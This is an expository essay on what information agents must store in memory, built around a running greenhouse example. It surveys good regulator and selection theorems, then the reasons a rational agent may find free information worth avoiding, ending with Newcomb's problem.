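Some agents plan using a learned model of how the world responds to their actions. An agent with limited capacity has to choose which features of the world to model. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) propose basing this choice on the calculations the agent will use the model for.

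The basic calculation is the Bellman update. It takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a number, usually an estimate of the reward to come, and computes

$$(B_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

This update is the expected reward of following $\pi$ for one step from state $s$, plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they yield the same update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with these updates will reach the same conclusions with either model.

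If none of the keeper's functions depends on the price of tomatoes, its model can leave the price out. A model fitted to predict all the keeper's readings could easily use most of its capacity on the price, if price movements were more complicated than the weather. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes this criticism of classical methods, which don't account for how the agent will use the model and so may include irrelevant features.

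How much an agent can leave out of its model depends on how many policies and functions it may need. If it may need all of them, only a completely accurate model is value-equivalent. Experiments by Grimm and colleagues illustrated the benefits of value-equivalent models over models fitted by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible. They also argue that value equivalence explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go without being given the rules.

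### Separate limits on memory and sensing

An agent may be limited both in how much it can observe and in how much it can remember. Fox and Tishby study both limits together in "passive" POMDPs, where actions have costs and rewards but don't change the state of the world, as in betting on a horse race.

Let $M_t$ be the memory state after observation $O_t$. On average over time, the agent can carry at most $R_M$ bits per step from one memory state to the next, and take in at most $R_S$ bits per step from its sensors. Fox and Tishby express this as three limits on the average information per step:

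$$I(M_{t-1},O_t;M_t) \le R_M + R_S,$$
$$I(M_{t-1};M_t \mid O_t) \le R_M, \qquad I(O_t;M_t \mid M_{t-1}) \le R_S.$$

The top line limits the total. On the bottom line, the left-hand limit covers what the agent has to remember because it could not learn it from the new observation, and the right-hand limit covers what it has to observe because it could not know it from memory. If something is available from both sources, the agent can either remember it or observe it again.

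The simulation with spells of weather ran for 30 steps and penalised only wrong guesses. An agent that can take in one bit per step needs no memory, because it should always follow the latest reading. Fox and Tishby found that an agent that senses less could keep the same accuracy if it had more memory. They found a similar trade-off in a simulation of ten races between three horses whose fitness changed over time. Before each race the agent saw two of the horses compete, and its memory state was an estimate of the fitness of all three.

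For a single step, Fox and Tishby give an algorithm that always finds the best memory rule. The rule has the same exponential form as the choice rule for an agent with costly attention. Planning over many steps is harder because each step's rule depends on the others. Suppose the greenhouse program stores nothing at noon and erases its record every afternoon. Changing only one of these rules brings no improvement, even if changing both would, because anything stored at noon would be erased, and a record kept through the afternoon would contain nothing from noon.

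Fox and Tishby's algorithm for tasks with many steps can get stuck in this way. It works forwards to calculate what the agent would remember under its current rules, then backwards to improve each rule in turn. They prove that its results approach a plan that no change to a single step could improve, but that plan may still be worse than the best one. They leave the general case, where the agent's actions also change the world and what it will observe, to later work.

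## What to store when later goals are unknown

The keeper can forget the price because it knows at noon that its evening decision will concern only frost. A program that learns its task after filling its memory can't use the task to decide what to forget. One influential answer is that such a program needs a model of its surroundings, because anything that controls a system well needs a model of that system. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made this claim for all regulators, from airport control towers to brains.

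### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setup, a system is in state $s$ with some fixed probability, the regulator takes action $a$, and the two together determine an outcome. The best regulator produces outcomes with the lowest entropy, which is also how Touchette and Lloyd measured success. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
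2. It could then take one of these actions more often and the other less. If it favours the outcome that is already more common overall, the distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven and its entropy falls.
3. But no regulator has lower entropy than the best one. So in any given state, all the actions that the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome.
4. It therefore loses nothing by picking one of those actions and always taking it in that state.

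The simplest of the best regulators is therefore a function from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models in this sense, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

This is a weak sense of "model". In the greenhouse, heating every night costs 1 whatever the weather. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero and no regulator can do better. "Always heat" is a function from states to actions, so it counts as a model of the weather by this definition, even though a program can follow it without any information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues also object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the function may assign the same action to every state.

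The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the state. A regulator that copied the state to its output could then count as a model, even though it had nothing to infer. For these reasons, Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics.

### Wentworth's version

Wentworth first replaces low entropy with expected utility and gives the agent data, $x$, instead of the state. Because the posterior belief is a sufficient statistic, any optimal agent without needless variation acts as if it had calculated the posterior and thrown the data away. But it may do something else internally, like the greenhouse program that just copies the frost reading into a bit.

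Wentworth adds a delay to reach a conclusion about what the agent stores. The agent sees $x$, selects a memory state, and can then no longer consult $x$. A second piece of data determines which decision problem the agent faces, and the agent acts on that data and its memory state. A strategy gives an action for every problem it might face. To keep the proof short, Wentworth assumes that there is only one best strategy for any given $x$.

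1. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ lead to the same posterior. Every later problem is then the same maximisation after either, so the best strategy is the same. Separate memory states would bring no benefit, and the smallest sufficient memory merges the two.
2. Suppose instead that $x$ and $x'$ lead to different posteriors. The set of problems is "sufficiently rich" if, for every such pair, at least one problem has a different best action under the two beliefs.
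3. If $x$ and $x'$ shared a memory state, the agent would have to act the same way in that problem after both. It would fall short of the best after at least one of them, so an optimal agent needs separate memory states.
4. The memory states of the smallest sufficient memory therefore correspond one to one with the possible posteriors.

Step 3 applies to any optimal agent, even one that stores far more than it needs. Its memory must always contain enough to work out the posterior. Only step 1 depends on keeping the memory small. If several strategies are equally good, the agent keeps its memory smallest by using the same strategy wherever it can, though Wentworth only sketches this case.

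The result rests on four conditions:

- The agent makes the best possible decisions by expected utility.
- Data arrive in at least two parts, and the agent has to carry information from the earlier part until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later data can pose enough different problems to separate any two beliefs that the earlier data might produce.

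The correspondence does not determine the form of the memory. An agent could number its memory states in any order, and no state has to contain a list of probabilities.

### A greenhouse program that learns its job in the evening

Suppose the greenhouse program sees the frost and price readings at noon, but the building's owner doesn't tell it until evening whether it is the keeper or the trader. The right action depends on frost for the keeper and on price for the trader. Any two of the four possible combinations of readings differ in frost, price or both, so the program needs four memory states to keep both readings, even though it will use only one. If it knew its job at noon, it would need only half the memory.

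The difference grows with the number of readings. If there are thirty independent yes-or-no readings and the evening's task will depend on one of them, a program that knows which one needs to store only 1 bit, while a program that doesn't know must store all 30. The same problem arises if somebody corrects an agent's goal after it has stored its observations, since a keeper that has discarded the price can't trade well that evening.

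If the program has room for only one bit, the best record depends on how likely it is to get each job:

| Chance of being the keeper | Best use of one bit |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Record the price |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Record whether there is no frost and a high price |
| Above 2/3 | Record the frost |

When the two jobs are equally likely, the program faces the same problem as the owner, with all the payoffs halved. More generally, an agent that can assign probabilities to its future goals can combine those goals into one utility function and use it to choose what to store.

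Wentworth's theorem requires the best possible play in every problem that might arise, however unlikely. Even if the program has a 99% chance of being the keeper, it must record the price to play perfectly. But if it forgot the price, it would lose only 0.01 on average, because it would lose 1 on one evening in a hundred. An agent that must spend resources on storage might reasonably accept that loss.

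The two jobs are a rich enough set of problems here only because the readings are accurate, so just four posteriors are possible. Suppose the noon display instead forecasts frost with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.6. The keeper should heat in both cases, and the trader has no use for either number, so the program can forget which forecast it saw.

The program would need to remember the forecast if the cost of heating could vary and the program learned the cost only in the evening. At a cost of $c$, the keeper should heat if the probability of frost is above $c/10$, so at a cost of 4 the keeper should heat if the probability is 0.6 but not if it is 0.3. If any cost from 0 to 10 is possible, then for any two probabilities there is a cost at which the keeper should heat for one but not the other, so the program must remember the exact probability. If the cost can only be 1, 2 or 4, the program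 only needs to remember whether the probability is below 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4, or above 0.4.

So an agent doesn't need to store distinctions that don't affect any of its possible tasks. The richness condition comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, since it requires every difference in belief to matter to some decision. It also requires unlimited precision. If the probability of frost can take any value, no finite memory can store it exactly, and Wentworth's theorem doesn't cover an agent that stores a good approximation.

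### Agents that only come close

Selection theorems infer an agent's internal structure from its good performance. To cover realistic agents, they have to allow for some regret. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove such a theorem for agents that can pursue many goals over many steps. It concerns what an agent has learned about how the world responds to its actions. This knowledge is part of the agent's memory state if that state includes learned parameters.

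The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes directly, and the agent has at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent has some chance of reaching any state from any other. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". Its depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

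The theorem applies to an agent that follows a deterministic policy. For every composite goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such a policy with different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat T$ of each transition probability $T$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat T - T| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

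The method asks the agent to choose between two incompatible predictions. Suppose that a frosty night has an 80% chance of leading straight to another frosty night. The goal concerns the next ten frosty nights. The agent succeeds if it heats tonight and at most $k$ of those ten nights lead to another frost, or if it leaves the heater off tonight and more than $k$ of them do. The goal also fixes what the agent must do on each of the ten nights, so only its first action is a real choice. It has depth 21, with one simple goal for the first action and two for each of the ten trials. These are the chances of success:

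| $k$ | "At most $k$" | "More than $k$" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

An optimal agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 8. The switch always occurs at the median number of frosts, which is close to ten times the transition probability, so an observer who sees the switch at 8 can conclude that the probability is about 0.8.

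An agent's choices narrow down the probability even if its chance of success can be as low as 40% of the best possible. Such an agent can make the worse choice at $k = 7$ or $k = 8$, where the two choices have fairly similar chances of success, but not at 6 or 9. The switch must therefore occur at 7, 8 or 9, which places the probability between about 0.7 and 0.9.

For the same transition probability of 0.8, the theorem limits the error as follows:

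| Depth of goals | Success at least 90% of the best | At least 50% | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2,001 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.040 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 2,001 must still know the probability to within 0.04. In this table, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes goals about a hundred times as deep. For a nearly optimal agent, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

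The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error limit at depth 201 and 90% of the best success rate is just over 0.01, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible. The agent also doesn't have to know how variables affect each other at a single moment. If cold weather and high prices tend to occur together, it has to know how often they do, but not whether the cold raises the price.

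### Goals one step ahead

The formula gives no useful limit at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could give one for goals the agent must achieve at its next step. To pursue such goals optimally, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to each set of target states. In a world where every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Any pattern of choices is consistent with such a world, so an observer can't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for a single transition probability.

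The agent's choices may still carry some information, because if an optimal agent chooses one action over another, the chosen action makes the target at least as likely as the other would. An agent whose future tasks are all of this kind can therefore store a ranking of its actions for each target and forget how likely each action is to succeed.

This depends on the kind of goal as well as on how far ahead the agent looks. The keeper's decision is over by morning, but if the cost of heating can vary, an observer can infer the probability of frost from the cost at which the keeper stops heating. One-step goals about reaching a state don't vary the stakes in this way.

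### What the policy contains

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the method still worked reasonably well. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most.

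These agents planned with an explicit model they had learned from experience, although the method had access only to their choices. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one. It doesn't show that an agent built without an explicit model acquires one in training.

The theorem doesn't show this either. It proves that the policy determines the transition probabilities, but that could also be true of a program that looks up the right action for every history and goal in a huge table. An observer could extract the probabilities from the table, but no single part of the program would represent them, and the program would not use them to plan. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it.

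One can also object that Richens and colleagues designed the goals for the proof. Few people would ask a robot to bet on how many times in ten a certain transition will occur, and an agent might do well at useful tasks but badly at these bets. They reply that the proof needs only a small set of such goals and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too, but they leave identifying those sets to later work. Until someone does, good performance on an ordinary collection of tasks is only suggestive evidence that an agent satisfies the theorem's conditions.

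### Bets about the future

An agent that sees the whole state at every step doesn't need to remember past observations to know the current state. Richens and colleagues left open how their result would change when the agent sees only part of the state. Nayebi (2026) addresses this case in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The proofs allow the agent to choose at random and require a limit only on its average regret, so it may fail badly at some tasks.

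Nayebi reduces prediction to betting. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, such as "leave the heater off tonight, and the morning display shows frost damage". The agent bets on whether the observations will fall in that set. The environment then carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. Let the margin $m$ be the distance between one half and the probability that the observations fall in the set. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$.

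Suppose the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$. Its chance of success is

$$(1-w)\left(\tfrac12+m\right) + w\left(\tfrac12-m\right) = \tfrac12 + m - 2mw.$$

Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable chance:

$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12+m} = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the probability of the event is 0.75, the margin is 0.25 and the fraction on the right is 1/1.5, or 2/3. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 therefore makes the wrong bet with a probability of at most 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 0.075. At this limit it wins 71.25% of the time, which is 95% of the 75% it could have won.

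Regret tells us less about how often the agent errs when the bets are almost equally good. At a margin of 0.05, an agent with the same regret could make the wrong bet 27.5% of the time, because each mistake adds so little regret.

If the regret is 0.05 only on average, the agent may have made most of its errors on the tests with large margins. To bound the error rate on those tests, we also have to divide by their share of all tests. If half the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent's average probability of a wrong bet on them can be as high as 0.15.

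Relying on averages also weakens the result for agents that see the whole state. For these agents, Nayebi uses bets on repeated transitions, much like those in the frost example. The average error in the recovered transition probabilities falls as trials increase, but a part proportional to the average regret remains. An agent can have low average regret and still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

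### What these bets require of memory

Suppose two histories end with the same observation, as two different noons do once the evening display is blank. If the agent has put both in the same memory state, it must bet the same way after both. Now take a test whose event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ after the other. If the agent bets on the event with probability $q$, it makes the wrong bet with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second. These average one half, whatever $q$ is. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least

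$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

which is 1/3 for $\gamma = 0.25$.

Nayebi applies this to pairs of histories and tests drawn at random. If the average regret is 0.05, at most 15% of the draws can pair histories that the agent has merged but that call for opposite bets at this margin. An agent that does well on such tests must therefore keep most of these distinctions in memory. It can lose some of the posterior, whereas under Wentworth's conditions it would have to keep all of it.

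An agent can even make every bet optimally without remembering how confident it should be. Nayebi gives an example in which the future observations will be either all 0 or all 1. If all 0 has a probability above one half, the best bet on every test is the one that wins in that case. An agent that assigns all 0 a probability of 0.6 will therefore bet exactly like one that assigns it 0.9, and neither needs to store the probability.

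Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, so that its choice depends on how probable the event is. The chance of winning at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals the event's probability, just as the keeper's choices at different heating costs reveal the probability of frost. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error of the recovered probability is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. With a single lottery, the error could be 0.5 even for an optimal agent.

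These conclusions apply only if enough of the tests are informative. Where frost comes one night in a hundred, a program without any memory can bet against frost every night and have an average regret of only 0.01. Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring that clear bets in favour and clear bets against both occur reasonably often. He states that the tests determine what the agent has to represent, and that no theorem of this kind can show that it must draw distinctions its goals never test.

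Some of the paper's further results are weaker than their names suggest. If the tests fall into groups, such as weather and prices, an agent with low regret must remember the distinctions that each group tests. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the memory doesn't need a separate part for each group. If the greenhouse program numbered its four memory states at random, its memory would have no such parts and would still meet the condition.

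He also proves that memory must track any hidden condition that often reverses the best bet. He compares the variables that track such conditions to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but the proof requires only that memory differ between conditions that call for different bets.

Nayebi also shows that two agents must have the same memory, apart from the labels, if their regret approaches zero on the same tests, the tests cover every relevant difference, and neither agent draws distinctions the tests don't require. The last condition has to be assumed because two real agents could do equally well even if one kept a great deal of extra information.

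### Beliefs as an observer's interpretation

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model of their surroundings. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconcile these agents with Conant and Ashby's idea by redefining what it means to have a model. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensor input. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and the theorem covers only deterministic systems.

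The observer first chooses a "good set" of the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of combined states that the system never leaves once inside. For a given internal state of the agent, the observer can then say that the agent "believes" the environment is in one of the states that occur with that internal state in the regulating set.

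For a greenhouse program that heats every night, the list contains both frost and no frost. The program has a belief in this sense, but a trivial one that rules nothing out. Virgo and colleagues similarly answer the apparent counterexamples from artificial life by saying that those agents have models too, but that the models may be trivial.

The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. One example is the program that copies the frost reading into a bit and heats if the bit is set. If the observer counts every evening without crop damage as a success, a set bit is safe whether or not frost comes, because heating never harms the crop. The largest regulating set therefore pairs the set bit with both frost and no frost, so the set bit expresses no belief about the weather. If the observer instead uses a smaller regulating set, containing only the combinations that occur when the sensor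 works, the set bit means that frost is coming. Virgo and colleagues allow the observer to choose either set.

If the observer also counts needless heating as a failure, a set bit on a frost-free night is no longer a success, and only the second interpretation remains. The program and the weather have not changed, but the observer has attributed a different goal to the program and so must attribute a different belief to it.

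Whether the program puts two noons in the same memory state does not depend on an observer's interpretation. Anyone can check by running the program and comparing its memory after each noon. The theorems of Wentworth and Nayebi concern which histories an agent distinguishes in memory. An observer needs an interpretation like the one Virgo and colleagues describe to call a memory state a belief that frost is coming.

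## Utility functions and situations that make information worth avoiding

When one of the conditions of Good's theorem fails, an agent may have good reason to refuse free information. It may prefer ignorance for its own sake, or it may expect the information to make it or someone else act worse. We can distinguish these cases by asking whether the agent would still refuse if it were sure that everyone, including itself, would act as if it had not looked. If it would, it is not using ignorance to influence anyone's actions.

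### Utility that depends on beliefs

Schwarz describes a choice between a crime novel and a biography. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to a reader who doesn't know who the villain is and 2 to one who does, while the biography is worth 6. A reader who sees a plot summary first will choose the biography and get 6 instead of 10. Good's proof requires each action to have the same utility in each state before and after the observation, but the summary lowers the utility of reading the novel. One reply is that reading a novel without knowing the ending is a different action from reading it with that knowledge. In that case the summary takes away the reader's best action, and the proof also requires the same actions to be available after the observation.

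An agent's utility can also depend on its beliefs directly. Suppose the keeper's utility function has an extra term $\varphi(q)$, where $q$ is its probability of frost once it has looked or decided not to. Bayesian updating leaves the average posterior equal to the prior, so the shape of $\varphi$ determines whether news raises or lowers this term on average. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, news makes no difference to it. If $\varphi$ is concave (bends downwards), news lowers it, and if $\varphi$ is convex, news raises it. An accurate frost reading is worth 0.8 to the keeper's decisions. Adding the effect on three possible terms gives these totals:

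| Extra term | Average without the reading | Average with the reading | Total value of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-10q$ | −2 | −2 | 0.8 |
| $-10q^2$ | −0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |
| $-10\sqrt{q}$ | −4.47 | −2 | 3.27 |

All three terms are 0 when frost is impossible and −10 when it is certain, so a dislike of expecting frost is not enough to make the keeper avoid the display. With the concave term, a mild suspicion of frost bothers the keeper little and certainty is far worse, so the keeper should refuse the reading. With the convex term, the same suspicion is already almost half as bad as certainty, so the keeper should want the reading.

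A keeper with the concave term should still accept some information. Its best display shows "no frost" on 46% of frost-free nights and stays blank otherwise. A blank display raises the keeper's probability of frost only from 0.20 to 0.32. The keeper loses 0.23 on its feelings but saves 0.37 on heating. Even a display that shows only good news makes the keeper feel worse on average, because a Bayesian agent treats a blank display as evidence of frost.

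In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) extend expected utility to agents that have feelings about the future before uncertainty resolves. They show that these feelings can make plans inconsistent over time. For example, an agent might plan a safe investment to spare itself a month of worry, then prefer a risky one when the month is over and there is no worry left to prevent.

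Golman and Loewenstein point out that people often decline free medical tests, even when they only have to tick a box while giving a blood sample and the result could affect their treatment. A concave term would explain this, but so would some of the mechanisms below.

### Preferences about when news arrives

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask readers to imagine that everything they will consume in their lives is already fixed but unknown to them. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about consumption would not pay to learn this now, because it can't use the information.

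*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for agents that might pay to learn an outcome earlier or later. No single utility function over payoffs can represent such preferences. Instead, the agent works out the expected utility $v$ it would have after each possible piece of news, applies a function $\varphi$ to each $v$, and averages the results.

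Suppose a prize that arrives next month is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. With $\varphi(v) = v^2/10$, hearing the result today is worth 5 on average, because $\varphi(10) = 10$ and $\varphi(0) = 0$. If the agent waits, its expected prize $v$ stays at 5 for the month, which is worth only 2.5. With the concave function $\sqrt{10v}$, hearing today is still worth 5 but waiting is worth 7.07, so the agent would rather hear later.

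People's preferences for how they receive information seem to depend on what they are uncertain about. In the experiment in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, most subjects chose to learn an unknown amount gradually but an unknown probability all at once, for losses as well as gains. Kreps and Porteus's theory predicts the same preference for amounts and probabilities. Dillenberger links an agent's attitude to risk with its intrinsic preference for information, in a model where agents prefer to learn everything at once.

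Agents of these kinds value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, even when nobody can act on the news. This need not be a mistake. Kreps and Porteus offer their axioms as a norm as well as a description of behaviour, and an agent that refuses a reading because its $\varphi$ is concave is maximising its utility function.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. This depends on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers lottery $A$ to lottery $B$, it also prefers a 50% chance of $A$ to a 50% chance of $B$ when it gets the same thing otherwise, and likewise for any other percentage. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any agent that violates this axiom will avoid information in some situation.

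Suppose a cautious keeper can see a frost forecast that is right 85% of the time. The keeper gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It values an option by starting from the worst utility it might get, then adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

1. If the keeper does not look, it heats every night and gets −1 for certain.
2. If it looks and sees "no frost", there is a 95.8% chance that no frost will come. Leaving the heater off is then worth −10 + 10 × 0.958² = −0.83. This is better than −1, so it leaves the heater off.
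3. Before looking, the keeper can foresee this. Following the forecast would lead to 0 with probability 0.68, −1 with probability 0.29 and −10 with probability 0.03. It values this prospect at −10 + 9 × 0.97² + 1 × 0.68² = −1.07.
4. Since −1.07 is worse than −1, the keeper should refuse to look.

The ordinary keeper would gain 0.41 from the same forecast. The cautious keeper would lose nothing by looking if it could commit to heating regardless of the forecast. Because it can't, it avoids the forecast to control its own later choice.

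Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, attributes such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence. In this example, the risk is the 3% chance that the forecast will lead the keeper to leave the heater off before a frost. Buchak argues that seeking more evidence is not instrumentally rational when the possible gains do not outweigh this risk.

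Perfect information carries no such risk. Schlee (1991) shows in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* that its value is never negative if the agent satisfies a weak dominance axiom. An agent that knows the state can do at least as well in every state as it would have done without looking, so even the cautious keeper should accept a perfect frost reading.

Wakker's result supports the independence axiom only if avoiding information is irrational. Someone who thinks it reasonable to give bad outcomes extra weight can reply that the same reason justifies refusing the forecast. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, adds that Wakker's defence of the axiom applies to one setting, in which every probability distribution over a fixed list of prizes counts as a lottery.

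### Beliefs without definite probabilities

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has a definite probability for each state. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but has no idea how probable frost is. It can bet on heads, winning 3 or losing 2, for an expected gain of 0.5. A lamp lights up if the coin lands heads and frost is coming, or if it lands tails and no frost is coming.

The probability of heads equals the probability of frost if the lamp is on, and the probability of no frost if it is off. Either probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so an agent that judges each action by its lowest possible expected utility will refuse the bet in both cases. It would have accepted the bet before looking at the lamp, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 to avoid looking.

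Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs who follow plausible decision rules. They note that this conclusion depends on how the agent handles a sequence of decisions. In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a related criticism of theories on which it is rational to dislike unknown probabilities. They argued that anyone who holds such a theory must also accept aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs, which most economists would call irrational.

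### When other people react

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can make everybody worse off. Suppose two farmers each have utility equal to the square root of their income. One will receive 100 if the summer is wet, the other will receive 100 if it is dry, and wet and dry summers are equally likely. If they agree in advance to split the money equally, each gets 50 for certain, which gives each a utility of 7.07.

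If an accurate forecast becomes public before they sign, the farmer who is going to receive 100 has no reason to share, so one ends up with a utility of 10 and the other with 0. Before the forecast, each farmer's expected utility is therefore only 5, the same as from a guaranteed income of 25. Each would give up as much as half of the 50 to delay the forecast until after they have signed. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the forecast removes the option of trading on those terms.

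A farmer who could see the forecast in secret would benefit by keeping the 100 in a good year and sharing in a bad one, for an average utility of 8.54. But if the other farmer knew about the secret forecast, they would take an offer to share as a sign that the first farmer faced a bad year, and would decline. Both would be back to an average utility of 5. An agent can therefore gain by proving that it is ignorant. Both farmers are rational, and they care about ignorance only for its effect on the trade.

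In a case Schwarz describes, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would choose without any evidence, and has already put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. A friend who saw this offers you a note about which box has the dollar, and the note is right 90% of the time. You are sure to get the dollar if you follow your inclination, but if you read the note, you will take the box it names, for an expected 90 cents. Like the cautious keeper, you would have no reason to refuse the note if you could commit to ignoring it.

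### When the agent cannot trust its later self

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly and then maximise the same utility function. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who can't expect to update correctly. Ulysses believes the sirens' song will make him stop thinking the rocks are dangerous, so he has reason not to hear it.

The same can happen to a greenhouse program with a fault. Suppose the keeper sometimes looks at an accurate frost display and becomes certain of the opposite of what it showed. If this happens with probability $e$, looking gives an expected utility of $-0.2 - 2.6e$. When $e$ is above 0.31, this is lower than the −1 from heating every night without looking, so refusing to look is rational, even though the fault itself is a failure of rationality.

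A later self can also process evidence correctly but want something different from the present self. In 2000 the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti studied present-biased agents, who may stay ignorant to discipline themselves. Suppose an agent can do something tomorrow that is worth 3 to it immediately but will later cause harm of either 4 or 10, with equal probability. Today the agent gives the harm full weight, so it wants its later self to abstain in both cases. Tomorrow it will give the harm only half weight.

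If the agent stays ignorant, the expected harm of 7 will count as 3.5 tomorrow, so it will abstain. If it learns that the harm is only 4, the harm will count as 2 and the agent will give in. By today's standard, that is a loss of 1 with probability one half, so the information is worth −0.5. If the harm were instead either 0 or 14, with the same expected value, the information would be worth 1.5, because the agent's present and future selves would agree on what to do in each case.

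### A reason to forget

In 2002 Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole applied the same idea to memory. An agent with a bias towards the present tends to give up on difficult tasks too soon. Confidence in its own ability can offset this, so the agent may benefit from forgetting bad news about itself.

Suppose a task takes effort with a disutility of 3 tomorrow, and success brings a reward worth 8 later. The agent is certain to succeed if its ability is high and has a 60% chance if its ability is low. Today it wants to try in either case, since 0.6 × 8 is more than 3. Tomorrow it will give the reward half weight, so it will try only if its chance of success is above 75%. Today it receives a bad report if its ability is low and no report if its ability is high.

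If high and low ability are equally likely, an agent that remembers the report will try only when its ability is high. An agent that always forgets bad reports will have no report to use tomorrow, so it will estimate its chance of success at 80% and try every time. By today's standard, it gains 1.8 whenever its ability is low, or 0.9 on average.

But if 70% of agents have low ability, always forgetting bad reports makes an agent worse off. An agent that knows it forgets them can't take the absence of one as good news, so it puts its chance of success at 72% and gives up even when its ability is high. It loses 5 in the 30% of cases where its ability is high, an average loss of 1.5.

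So a complete memory can lower expected utility as the earlier self measures it. This cannot happen when every later decision serves the same utility function. Both kinds of strategic ignorance would be pointless if the agent could commit its later self to a choice in advance. Economists usually regard the bias as irrational and the ignorance as the earlier self's sensible response to it.

### Newcomb's problem

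In Good's proof, the probability of each state is the same whatever the agent does. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows what can happen when the probabilities vary with the agent's choice. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone.

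Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good an outcome it indicates. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the box is full, so an evidential agent takes one box. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The opaque box's contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever those contents are, so a causal agent takes both.

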